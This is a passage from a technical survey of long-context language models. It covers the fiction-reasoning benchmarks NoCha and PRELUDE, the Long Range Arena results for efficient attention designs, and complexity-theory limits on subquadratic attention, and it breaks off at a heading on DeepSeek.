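Questions about fiction can test whether a reader combines events that no heading or name connects. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues asked readers of recent novels to write pairs of nearly identical claims about the books, one true and one false. The resulting test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. Other readers checked 152 individual claims and agreed with the intended answer on 148.

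Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong about a claim from Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, even though it had the whole novel in its window. The claim was that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child and disappeared in 1966. The model called this false because the text never explicitly names the father. The chapters set in 1966 don't establish which of two men is the father, but near the end of the book John tells Annie, the daughter of Emily's baby Laura, that he is her grandfather.

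Readers recorded how much of the book someone would need to check each of 121 of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models judged correctly. The first score column combines the scores of six commercial models that read whole books. The other columns show GPT-4o's scores when a keyword search gave it the most relevant excerpts, each about 285 words long.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Whole book, six models | 5 excerpts, GPT-4o | 25 excerpts, GPT-4o | 50 excerpts, GPT-4o |
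|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| One continuous passage | 39.7% | 47.6 | 22.9 | 43.8 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6 | 25.9 | 29.3 | 41.4 |

With 25 excerpts, GPT-4o did far better on claims that depend on a sentence or two than on claims that depend on the whole book, where it barely beat guessing. Increasing the number to 50 added 12 points on whole-book claims and only 2 on single-passage claims, which suggests that the extra excerpts supplied missing evidence. The sentence-level results come from only 15 pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

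The whole-book column includes models weaker than GPT-4o, so it cannot be used to judge whether reading the full book beats searching it. GPT-4o can be compared directly on about 350 pairs, where it scored 58.2% with the whole book and 51.0% with 50 excerpts, which made up 17% of a book on average. Separating the text therefore lowered accuracy, but by much less than one might expect from a test in which nearly half the claims require the whole book.

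Reading the full text also lowered some models' scores. For four collections of short stories, Karpinska and colleagues gave models either the one relevant story or the entire book. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the entire book, although the book contained the same story. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less, and those of the two Gemini models were fairly stable. All of these models date from 2024, so the differences between kinds of claim are more informative today than the scores.

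### What PRELUDE measures

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) designed *PRELUDE* as a test that a model could not pass by remembering what people have written about famous books. They had language models invent backstories for supporting characters in well-known novels, and people who knew the books judged whether each backstory fit. In one, Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, is born and raised in London. A single sentence giving his birthplace as Cambridge rules this out. In another, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studies an Indian medical text. The annotators rejected it partly because Faria never shows any medical knowledge, which only someone familiar with all of his scenes could know.

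Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the 795 items need evidence from more than one part of the book. This matches the share left after removing the 94 items in which a single detail contradicts the backstory, so it seems to include all 434 backstories that fit the book, 164 of them barely related to its plot. To accept a backstory that fits, a reader has to check the whole book for conflicts but may not need to combine one passage with another. Only 267 items, about a third, contain a contradiction that depends on the wider story.

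PRELUDE's main results compare models given no book text with models given 40 retrieved chunks, or 20,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score fell from 65.1 without the chunks to 60.7 with them, while GPT-4o's rose from 57.8 to 62.9. People scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 items, so retrieval was a weak substitute for knowing a book. The books average 408,000 tokens and no model read one in full, so the results don't show whether full reading would have worked better.

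The models' accuracy also overstated how well they understood the stories. On the human sample, the best systems answered 63% to 69% of items correctly, but gave a correct answer with valid reasoning on only 43% to 51%, compared with 79% for people.

### Passages and summaries

A summary is another kind of compact memory. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compared merging summaries of a book's chunks with updating a single running summary after each chunk. Merging produced more coherent summaries, while updating produced more detailed ones, and human readers sometimes preferred the detail. The BooookScore measure checks whether a summary is coherent, for example whether it introduces the people it mentions, but does not compare it with the book. A summary that left out a plot detail such as a servant's inability to read could therefore still get a perfect score.

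Yu and colleagues tested summaries as a source of answers by giving GPT-4o different kinds of evidence for about 100 questions from each of five tests. The search for the single passage and the 20 passages used the correct answer as well as the question, so these columns show what an unusually good search could achieve. The last two columns compare ordinary retrieved passages with retrieved summaries of the same total length.

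| Test | Random guessing | No book text | Best single passage | 20 passages | Ordinary passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteBench | 25.0 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 73.3 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 32.9 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 27.1 |
| NoCha, public part | 50.0 | 80.2 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 68.3 | 73.8 |
| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 59.0 |

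Periscope did almost as well with one passage as with 20 on InfiniteBench, so its strong results on that test are little evidence that it can connect distant events. Using only one passage lowered its scores by 16 to 18 points on NoCha and on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, so several passages were necessary there. On PRELUDE the difference was 6 points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions.

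Summaries worked about as well as the original text. Scores fell by at most 3 points on any test and rose on two, probably because a summary can cover more of the story in the same space. This supports the case for compact memory, at least for questions about the main events of a plot.

The public part of NoCha uses classic novels because the recent books are under copyright. Yu and colleagues describe this part as largely conquered, but their best score on it, 80.2%, came from GPT-4o without any book text. The score reflects how well GPT-4o remembers famous books, and is no evidence that models can now connect distant parts of an unfamiliar one. It is also not comparable with the earlier scores for pairs, because it is for single claims, where guessing gives 50%.

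### Facts that must be in view together

A question can depend on many distant facts without needing them all in one window. The claim about Emily Sparrow depends on who her baby was, who that baby's daughter was, and what John later says to the daughter. A model given the claim before it starts reading can go through the text in chunks, write down each fact as it appears, and judge the claim at the end. In principle, this method works for every item in NoCha and PRELUDE, because the model receives the claim or backstory along with the text.

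Yu and colleagues observed that people working on PRELUDE similarly formed a hypothesis, looked for the relevant passage, and revised the hypothesis. These readers could do this efficiently because they already knew the books and had a good idea where to look.

What matters is whether a reader who reaches a passage can tell that it will be needed later. This differs from task to task:

| Task | What the reader has to carry forward |
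|---|---|
| Count the entries of one kind | A running total |
| Build a document-structure tree | The latest branch |
| Track the characters in a novel | A list of characters with short descriptions |
| Check a claim known in advance | The facts that bear on the claim |
| Find any contradiction in a novel | Possibly every fact so far |

A list of characters stays short even for a long book. The three French novels have 159 character chains each on average, so a list with 50 tokens per chain would take about 8,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the novel's length. A program can also merge two entries when a novel reveals late that they are the same person, as in *Great Expectations*, where the convict whom Pip meets as a child turns out to be the unknown benefactor who supports him as a young man.

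The servant who cannot read is a harder case. A 50-token description written after chapter 3 would have to mention the servant's illiteracy and anything else about the servant that a later chapter might contradict. A model with both chapters in its window could at least compare them.

None of the tests above isolates this kind of task. An experiment could do so by having a model read a novel in chunks and take notes, once with the question given before the text and once with it given after. Both scores would then be compared with the model's score when it reads the whole novel at once. If the model failed only when the question came last, its difficulty would be knowing what to write down. If it failed both times but succeeded with the whole novel, its notes would have lost something that the passages provide only when read together.

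## How efficient attention performed on shared benchmarks

The inventors of the 2020 designs had each chosen their own tests, so *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani et al., 2020) tested ten efficient designs and a standard transformer on the same six tasks. Researchers still cite the scores, although later experiments have raised several doubts about what the scores measure.

### The six tasks

In every task, the model reads one long input and picks a label.

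| Task | Input | Length in tokens | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | A nested calculation with single digits | up to 2,000 | 10 |
| Text | A movie review, positive or negative, read byte by byte | up to 4,000 | 2 |
| Retrieval | Two research papers, with or without a citation between them, read byte by byte | 4,000 each | 2 |
| Image | A small gray photograph, read pixel by pixel | 1,024 | 10 |
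| Pathfinder | A drawing of two dots, with or without a dashed line joining them | 1,024 | 2 |
| Path-X | A larger drawing of the same kind | 16,384 | 2 |

A short ListOps example is MAX(4, 3, MIN(2, 3), 1, 0, MEDIAN(1, 5, 8, 9, 2)), which equals 5. In Retrieval, the model has to turn each paper into a vector separately, so attention never connects the two papers, and the task measures how well the model compresses a text.

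Within each task, all the designs had the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length. For Text, the models had six layers and eight heads and trained for 20,000 steps. Each model started from random numbers and learned only from the task's labeled examples. Tay and colleagues left out pretraining to separate its effect from that of the attention method, and so that researchers without large computers could run the tests. They warned that tuning each model separately might change the ranking.

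### Scores

The table shows accuracy in percent for the designs covered earlier, plus a baseline that uses only local attention. It leaves out Path-X, on which no model did better than guessing.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.05 | 64.02 | **59.29** | 40.83 | 74.87 | **55.01** |
| Transformer, full attention | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
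| Longformer | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
| Performer | 18.01 | **65.40** | 53.82 | **42.77** | **77.05** | 51.41 |
| Linformer | 35.70 | 53.94 | 52.27 | 38.56 | 76.34 | 51.36 |
| Reformer | **37.27** | 56.10 | 53.40 | 38.07 | 68.50 | 50.67 |
| Local attention | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |
| Guessing | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 34 |

BigBird's average score was slightly higher than the standard transformer's, and full attention did not come first on any task, so these results do not show that efficient attention is worse in general. Reformer had the best ListOps score of all eleven models but the worst Image score, and its average was 3.7 points below the transformer's.

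The rankings are so uneven that the winner depends on which tasks are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) recalculated the top three for different subsets of the tasks. Full attention moves into first place when Pathfinder is left out, but drops out of the top three when ListOps is left out. Performer rises to second in the latter case.

Performer's low average comes entirely from ListOps. Tay and colleagues suggested that designs like Performer may be less suited to nested data. However, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues found in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (2025) that simple guessing rules can produce both the high and the low ListOps scores. Always answering 0, or always answering 9, is right about 17% of the time. A program that reads only the outermost operation and answers 0 for a minimum, 4 for a median and 9 for a maximum is right about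 36% of the time. The 2020 models cluster around these two figures, so even the better ones may have learned little more than to read the outermost operation.

If Performer had learned that rule and scored 36 on ListOps, its average would have been 55.0, level with BigBird's. *FLARE* (2025) later reported a ListOps score of 35.90 for Performer, which suggests that this was possible.

### Speed and memory

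Tay and colleagues also timed the models on the Text task, using 16 of Google's TPU chips and batches of 32 reviews. They gave no times for Longformer.

| Model | Training steps per second, 1K tokens | Training steps per second, 4K tokens | Speed relative to full attention, 4K tokens | Memory per device, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 9.48 GB |
| Reformer | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.28 GB |
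| BigBird | 7.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.88 GB |
| Local attention | 9.2 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 1.37 GB |
| Linformer | 9.3 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 0.99 GB |
| Performer | 9.5 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.06 GB |

Reformer used less than a quarter of the transformer's memory at 4K tokens but was slower at every length tested. A method whose work grows more slowly with length can still be slower on shorter texts. For example, a method that needs 5,000n operations for n tokens does more work than one that needs n² on any text under 5,000 tokens. Reformer's hashing and sorting take extra time, while full attention mainly needs large matrix multiplications, which TPUs do very fast.

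The timings fit this explanation. Between 2K and 4K tokens, the time per step doubled for Reformer and increased by a factor of 3.5 for the transformer. If both trends continued, Reformer would take about 1.8 seconds per step at 8K tokens and the transformer 2.5, so Reformer would become faster somewhere between 4K and 8K. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* also describes hashing overhead as offsetting Reformer's better growth rate, though its efficiency ratings are one researcher's judgment.

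*FNet* (Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner example of how hardware can affect which method is faster at moderate lengths. Its model mixes tokens with a Fourier transform, which software can compute by matrix multiplication or by the fast Fourier transform. Both give the same result, but the work grows with n² for matrix multiplication and with n log n for the fast Fourier transform. On graphics processors, the fast Fourier transform was faster at every length from 512 to 8,192 tokens. On TPUs, matrix multiplication was faster up to about 4,096 tokens.

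Lee-Thorp and colleagues also note that the computation in BigBird's attention grows linearly with text length but quadratically with the number of global tokens, and the model needs enough of those tokens to perform well. This may be one reason BigBird was hardly faster than full attention.

The memory comparison is now out of date because FlashAttention avoids storing the attention scores. A single copy of those scores takes about 3 gigabytes for one 4K-token review across six layers and eight heads, so not storing them would remove most of Reformer's memory advantage in this test.

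### Short texts made long

In *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2021) object that the text tasks in Long Range Arena are either computer-generated, like ListOps, or artificially lengthened by reading text byte by byte. For example, a 4,000-byte movie review has about 700 words, or roughly 900 ordinary tokens, so reading it as bytes makes the input more than four times as long without adding any text.

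Tay and colleagues mention that models without pretraining get accuracies in the high 80s when they read the reviews word by word, but only in the mid-60s when they read them byte by byte. The opinions in the reviews are the same in both cases, so most of the added difficulty must come from learning how letters form words, which requires only nearby text.

To defend the tasks, Tay and colleagues took their best standard transformer for each one and calculated the average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to, weighted by attention strength. The distances were long on every task, which they took as evidence that the tasks require distant information. But they acknowledged that a better model might attend over shorter distances. The transformer for the review task classified only 64% of reviews correctly, so its attention distances are weak evidence of what the task requires.

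### Changes from one test to the next

Lee-Thorp and colleagues retrained the standard transformer with Long Range Arena's code and the same kind of hardware. Its average score rose from 54.39 to 55.83, above BigBird's. Its Pathfinder score rose from 71.40 to 80.38, a larger difference than the original table shows between Performer and Reformer, while its Text score fell by almost three points. Differences of a few points between designs are therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the researchers repeated each run.

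FNet averaged 55.30 on Long Range Arena without using attention. It mixes tokens with a Fourier transform, a fixed formula that doesn't depend on what the tokens are. When Lee-Thorp and colleagues pretrained FNet and BERT-base on ordinary text and tested them on GLUE, a collection of tasks with sentences and short passages, FNet averaged 76.7 and BERT-base 83.3. Replacing attention thus made a clear difference on short texts but almost none on Long Range Arena. If removing attention barely changes Long Range Arena scores, the smaller changes made by Reformer or Longformer are unlikely to show up in them.

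The Retrieval scores varied even more. *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (Jiang, Dang and Tong, 2023) collected results for the same models from different papers. The table compares the 2020 scores with scores from the 2021 paper that introduced Nyströmformer, another approximation of full attention.

| Model | Retrieval, 2020 | Retrieval, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.46 | 79.35 |
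| Reformer | 53.40 | 78.64 |
| Linformer | 52.27 | 79.37 |
| Performer | 53.82 | 78.62 |

All four models gained more than 20 points, and Reformer's deficit shrank from 4.1 points to 0.7, probably because of longer training. Xiong and colleagues call the original limit on training steps arbitrary and note that several groups had greatly improved their results on this task just by training for longer. The 2020 Retrieval scores, most of which were only a few points better than guessing, seem to come from models that had barely started to learn.

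More recent results don't all favor efficient attention. *FLARE* reports averages of 57.47 for full attention, 53.28 for Linformer and 51.54 for Performer. Most of full attention's lead over Linformer comes from Retrieval and Text. Performer scores 53.83 on Pathfinder, where its 77.05 was the top score in 2020. One of the Pathfinder results must reflect the training settings more than Performer's attention.

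### Training from scratch

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, tested whether the lack of pretraining had distorted the comparison. Before training a transformer on the labels, they trained it to fill in hidden tokens in the same examples, using no other data. They hid 50% of the pixels in the visual tasks, 15% of the bytes in the text tasks and 10% of the tokens in ListOps. In another version, the model predicted each next token instead. They kept the original model sizes.

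| Task | From scratch, 2020 | After filling in hidden tokens | After predicting next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 59.75 | 59.15 |
| Text | 64.27 | 89.27 | 88.81 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 88.64 | 90.38 |
| Image | 42.44 | 74.22 | 76.00 |
| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 88.45 | 88.49 |
| Path-X | 50 (guessing) | 87.73 | 88.05 |
| Average | 53.66 | 81.34 | 81.81 |

The average rose by about 28 points, whereas BigBird and Reformer had differed by only 4.3. Amos and colleagues report that large gains remained when models trained from scratch received the same total computation.

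The gain on ListOps is odd because the digits are random, so a model can rarely work out a hidden one from the rest. Pretraining may still teach the model how the brackets and operations fit together. On Path-X, the longest task, Amos and colleagues limited attention to blocks of 4,096 tokens and their neighbors to save computation, so the model that solved it also used a form of efficient attention.

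Larger transformers with rotary position encoding averaged 74.28 when trained from scratch and 86.21 after pretraining. S4, a state space model, averaged 86.09 when trained from scratch. It has no attention and instead carries a running summary of fixed size through the sequence. S4 had been far ahead of transformers on these tasks, which was a main argument for replacing attention on long inputs, but a short round of pretraining on the same examples erased that lead.

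The main experiments, which covered transformers and state space models, show that the 2020 scores greatly underestimated full attention. They did not cover the efficient designs Reformer, Linformer and Performer, which might have gained just as much.

### Comparisons after pretraining

Xiong and colleagues put each efficient attention method into the RoBERTa-large architecture and pretrained each resulting model from scratch for 100,000 steps, mostly on long documents, with inputs of 4,096 tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on three tasks with real documents: answering trivia questions, finding the document that contains an answer, and recognizing one-sided news.

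For comparison, small two-layer versions of the models were also trained without pretraining and tested on the three text tasks of Long Range Arena. The table shows both sets of results. Perplexity is measured on predicting hidden words rather than the next word. The trivia score is an F-score, and the document score depends on how high the model ranks the right document.

| Attention | Long Range Arena, text tasks | Perplexity | Trivia questions | Finding documents | One-sided news |
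|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local blocks | 61.4 | 3.39 | 72.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Sliding windows, as in Longformer | 61.6 | 3.47 | 70.7 | 83.2 | 95.3 |
| Reformer | 60.3 | 3.63 | 67.5 | 83.6 | 92.2 |
| Linformer | 59.3 | 4.14 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 88.7 |
| Performer | 61.0 | 5.58 | 31.9 | 66.8 | 94.9 |

The five methods scored within 2.3 points of each other on Long Range Arena, but after pretraining, their scores on trivia questions were 41 points apart. Performer scored slightly higher than Reformer without pretraining but far lower with it. A good score on Long Range Arena's small tests therefore did not predict a good score on real documents.

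Local-block attention, the simplest method, did best overall. Each token attends to its own block and half of each neighboring block, and a few global tokens connect the whole text. Reformer's hashing, which can match tokens at any distance, scored 5.4 points lower on trivia questions. Linformer and Performer did worse still. Performer's result is consistent with the large errors expected from its formula when tokens match strongly, since a trivia question often depends on finding one name.

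Linformer and Performer were at some disadvantage because Xiong and colleagues gave global tokens only to the other three methods. In the trivia task, every question token was global, which probably helped those three. But Linformer and Performer also had worse perplexity even before the models had seen any questions. Both processed text faster than local blocks during pretraining, so comparing the methods after a fixed number of steps could also have been unfair to them. With equal training time, local blocks still had the lowest perplexity, at 4.04 compared with 4.31 for Linformer and 6.36 for Performer.

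Further tests showed that the windows didn't need to overlap. Xiong and colleagues built a question-answering model that used separate blocks and matched Longformer with half the pretraining computation. This approach is close to splitting the document into chunks, except that global tokens carry some information between them. The result suggests that the trivia questions depend mostly on nearby text, as expected when a single passage contains the answer. It is therefore weak evidence of how well these models handle questions that connect distant chapters.

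The comparison also has no full-attention model. Xiong and colleagues kept each model's memory use close to 16 gigabytes, and in models of this size, one copy of full attention's scores for a 4,096-token input would take about 13 gigabytes. Their experiment ranks the efficient designs under realistic conditions but doesn't measure how far any of them falls below full attention.

### The 2025 reassessment

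Researchers still use Long Range Arena. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) reprints the 2020 scores as a baseline for a new design, and *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) uses the tasks to compare ways of setting a model's initial weights.

Miralles-González and colleagues examined how much of a good score requires information from distant tokens. They trained convolutional models, in which each layer combines a token's vector only with those of its closest neighbors. Each layer reaches two positions to either side in the narrowest version and 30 in the widest. The last column shows MEGA, which combines attention with moving averages and had the best published results.

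| Task | Transformer, 2020 | Convolution, 2 positions per layer | Convolution, 30 positions per layer | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 64.3 | 89.0 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| Retrieval | 57.5 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| ListOps | 36.4 | 45.2 | 52.7 | 63.1 |
| Image | 42.4 | 46.6 | 83.6 | 90.4 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 51.8 | 72.3 | 96.0 |

The narrow model for Text has four layers, so information can travel at most eight bytes in either direction. Each final vector therefore covers 17 bytes, or about three words. The model classifies the review from the average of these vectors, so it can combine positive and negative phrases from the whole text, but it can't connect a phrase on the first line with one on the last. It still came within 1.5 points of the best published score.

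Pathfinder is the main exception. The narrow model did little better than guessing, and even the wide one was 24 points behind MEGA. The task does depend on distant tokens, though partly because the 32-by-32 image is read row by row, which puts a pixel and the one directly below it 32 positions apart.

The reassessment also shows why transformers had scored so low. Miralles-González and colleagues trained a full-attention model with methods that limit overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning a general rule. For ListOps, they shuffled the numbers within each operation, which creates new examples with the same answers. For Pathfinder, they added easier drawings to the training set. For the text tasks, they trained the model to fill in hidden bytes while it learned the labels. They then changed one element at a time.

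| Position encoding | Methods against overfitting | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | yes | 85.7 |
| Sine and cosine waves | yes | 80.3 |
| Learned table, as in BERT | yes | 69.5 |
| Rotary | no | 65.0 |

Overfitting had the largest effect, at about 21 points. It was already visible in 2020, when Linformer classified 97% of its training images correctly but only 39% of the test images. Position encoding had the next largest effect, with rotary encoding scoring 16 points higher than a learned table. Rotary encoding favors nearby tokens, which probably helps on tasks where most useful information is local. *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2023) supports this explanation by showing that transformers score higher on Long Range Arena when attention is designed to favor nearby tokens and smooth changes, with no added learned parameters.

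These experiments explain why the transformer scored about 54 in 2020 instead of 85, but not why Reformer scored 50.67, because Miralles-González and colleagues did not retrain Reformer or the other efficient designs of 2020. Reformer may have lost points because hashing missed important pairs of tokens, or because it learned more slowly or overfitted more under settings that suited other models better. To separate these causes, researchers would have to pretrain Reformer and a full-attention model on the same long documents and tune both equally.

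## Whether efficient attention can match full attention in large models

Complexity theory can help show whether efficient attention is inherently worse than full attention, because it addresses what any fast method could do, however well it is trained. The large models that several companies have built with efficient attention since 2025 provide a different kind of evidence. MiniMax abandoned the approach for one model before returning to it.

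### A task that seems to need quadratic time

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, looked for a task that a simple transformer can do and no fast method can. They chose finding the least similar, or most similar, pair among n documents. Each document is represented by a vector with one entry per key word, which is 1 if the document contains the word and 0 otherwise. With the key words "apple", "tree", "computer" and "ten", the sentence "There are ten apples on the apple tree" becomes (1, 1, 0, 1). The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the number of key words they share divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

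The obvious method compares every pair of documents, making 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 documents. Alman and Yu prove that, unless a well-known conjecture is false, no method can process n documents in truly subquadratic time, meaning time that grows no faster than n^(2−ε) for some fixed ε above zero.

This is the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which BigBird's proof about the number of layers also assumes. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, which here means that the documents share no key word. According to the conjecture, no truly subquadratic algorithm can tell whether a list of n such vectors contains an orthogonal pair, once the number of key words is a large enough multiple of log n. Documents that share no key word have a similarity of zero, the lowest possible value, so a program that finds the least similar pair also determines whether an orthogonal pair exists.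 So does a program that only gets within a factor of 100 of the minimum, because 100 times zero is still zero. The proof for the most similar pair is much more complicated and requires longer vectors.

A single attention head can detect an orthogonal pair, meaning two documents that share no key words. Suppose there are 100 documents and 20 key words, and each document is one token. Alman and Yu choose the query and key matrices so that the score of two documents is −3 ln(100) times the number of key words they share. Before softmax divides by the total weight, a document gets a weight of 1 if it shares no key words with the querying document and at most one millionth if it shares any. Each document's value is its number of key words. They also add an empty document, with a weight of 1 and a value of 0, to keep the total weight from becoming tiny.

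If a document has a partner with no words in common, the head's output for it is at least 1/101, or about 0.0099. If every pair shares a word, no output can exceed 100 × 20 × 0.000001 = 0.002. A final step only has to check whether any output is above a threshold between 0.002 and 0.0099.

If the conjecture holds, every model that runs in truly subquadratic time fails at this task on large enough inputs, whether it uses sliding windows, random features or no attention at all. But the limit applies to total running time, so the quadratic work can also happen outside the attention layers, in a long chain of reasoning or in a program that compares the documents in a loop.

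### The conjecture that fell and the one that survives

Alman and Yu present their results mainly under a different assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether N variables can be set to true or false so that every clause of a formula is satisfied, where each clause has up to k alternatives. Trying every setting takes about 2^N steps. Under SETH, this is nearly the best possible, meaning that for every ε above zero, there is a k for which k-SAT takes at least about 2^((1−ε)N) steps.

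SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, through a reduction that Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, illustrates with a small formula:

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

1. Split the variables into two halves, here the x's and the y's.
2. For each way of setting one half, write a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if this half already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't.
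3. Look for a vector from the first half and one from the second that are orthogonal.

Setting x₁ false and x₂ true satisfies the last two clauses, which gives (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ true and y₂ false satisfies only the first clause, which gives (0, 1, 1). The two vectors are orthogonal, so together these settings satisfy the whole formula. If both y's are false, the second vector is (1, 1, 0), and the dot product is 1 because neither half satisfies the first clause.

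With N variables, each list has about 2^(N/2) vectors, so comparing all pairs takes about 2^N steps. An algorithm for orthogonal vectors that ran in n^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, and SETH rules that out.

SETH turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than N, as the theory blog Computational Complexity reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Earlier in October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had refuted two other standard assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic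 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), one about finding three numbers that add up to zero and one about shortest paths in networks, but the results on attention don't depend on either.

The new algorithm has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

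Computational Complexity points out that the consequences of a hypothesis may still be true even if the hypothesis is false. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is one such consequence. By the reduction above, a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for k-SAT, but not the reverse. In November 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) described the conjecture as still open, with known algorithms only slightly better than comparing all pairs.

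Chukhin also proves a version of the conjecture without any assumption, for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers and somewhat longer vectors. This is weak support for the full conjecture, because such circuits are poor at some tasks that computers do easily. For example, they need exponentially many gates to tell whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, which a program can do in one pass.

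Alman and Yu's main results therefore still have a plausible basis, since they also follow from the orthogonal vectors conjecture. But that conjecture probably deserves less confidence than it did in September. Researchers had believed SETH partly because decades of effort had failed to refute it, and the evidence for the orthogonal vectors conjecture is similar.

### Approximating attention

A model might not need exact attention, so efficient designs could escape such limits by accepting small errors. In September 2026, a month before SETH was refuted, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) argued in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that accepting even large errors doesn't help.

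Earlier proofs had ruled out fast algorithms only for extremely precise approximations. They left open the possibility of a linear-time algorithm with a negligible error, such as n^(−100). Haverbeck and colleagues assume values between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. They prove that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs.

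The proof uses attention to detect close pairs of vectors. Suppose there are 1,000 real keys with a value of 1 and 1,000 dummy keys with a value of 0. The scores are scaled so that, before softmax normalizes them, a real key close to the query has a weight of 10¹², a dummy key 10⁶, and a distant real key 1. These numbers are invented, but the proof ranks the weights in the same order. If one real key is close, it outweighs all the dummies together and the output is about 0.999. If none is close, the output is about 0.000001. An approximation that is off by 0.49 can still distinguish the two cases. Repeating the test with different distance thresholds finds a nearly closest pair, and finding such a pair takes essentially quadratic time under SETH.

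Haverbeck and colleagues extend the result to text generation. Even if a program spends a long time organizing the KV cache in advance, it must still read nearly the whole cache to guarantee a useful approximation for a new query. The same is true of reliably finding a small set of keys that receives most of the attention, which is what sparse attention methods try to do, even when one key receives almost all of it.

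These theorems now rest on a false assumption, so as stated they rule out nothing. They can probably be repaired, at least in part. *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (2018) proves that a truly subquadratic algorithm for finding an approximately closest pair would give one for the orthogonal vectors problem, and vice versa. It also extends this equivalence to the case where a program can process one set of vectors in advance. But it allows longer vectors than Haverbeck and colleagues do, and theirs contain only zeros and ones, so someone would have to check that its results apply to their setting.

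The surviving conjecture, the orthogonal vectors conjecture, does imply a limit on precise attention. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) uses attention to find the largest dot product between a query and any key. If each value is the same vector as its key, the dot product of the query with attention's output is a weighted average of the query's scores. When all scores are multiplied by β before softmax, this average is at most ln(n)/β below the maximum, where n is the number of keys. For a million keys and β = 40, the gap is at most 0.35, so if the scores are whole numbers, rounding gives the exact maximum. Under the conjecture, finding the maximum for every query takes essentially quadratic time once the vectors' dimension grows with n, however slowly. However, the reduction allows entries that grow polynomially with n, which Haverbeck and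 colleagues consider unrealistic.

For vectors of fixed length d, Huang and Chen give a truly subquadratic algorithm. Ignoring slowly growing factors, it takes n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. This is almost linear for d = 2 or 3 and n^1.6 for d = 8. For an attention head of size 128, the exponent is 1.97, which reduces the number of steps at a million tokens by a factor of about 1.5. The ignored factors would more than cancel this reduction.

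All the results so far concern worst cases. They show that every fast method fails on some inputs, but not that it fails on ordinary text. A trained model produces its own queries and keys, and training can make the important keys easy to find. The theorems are also of little use for predicting running time at realistic lengths. At a million tokens, a method that takes n^1.9 steps saves only a factor of 4 over one that takes n² steps. A quadratic method that does a hundredth of the work per pair saves far more, and none of the theorems above rules it out.

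### DeepSeek's learned selection

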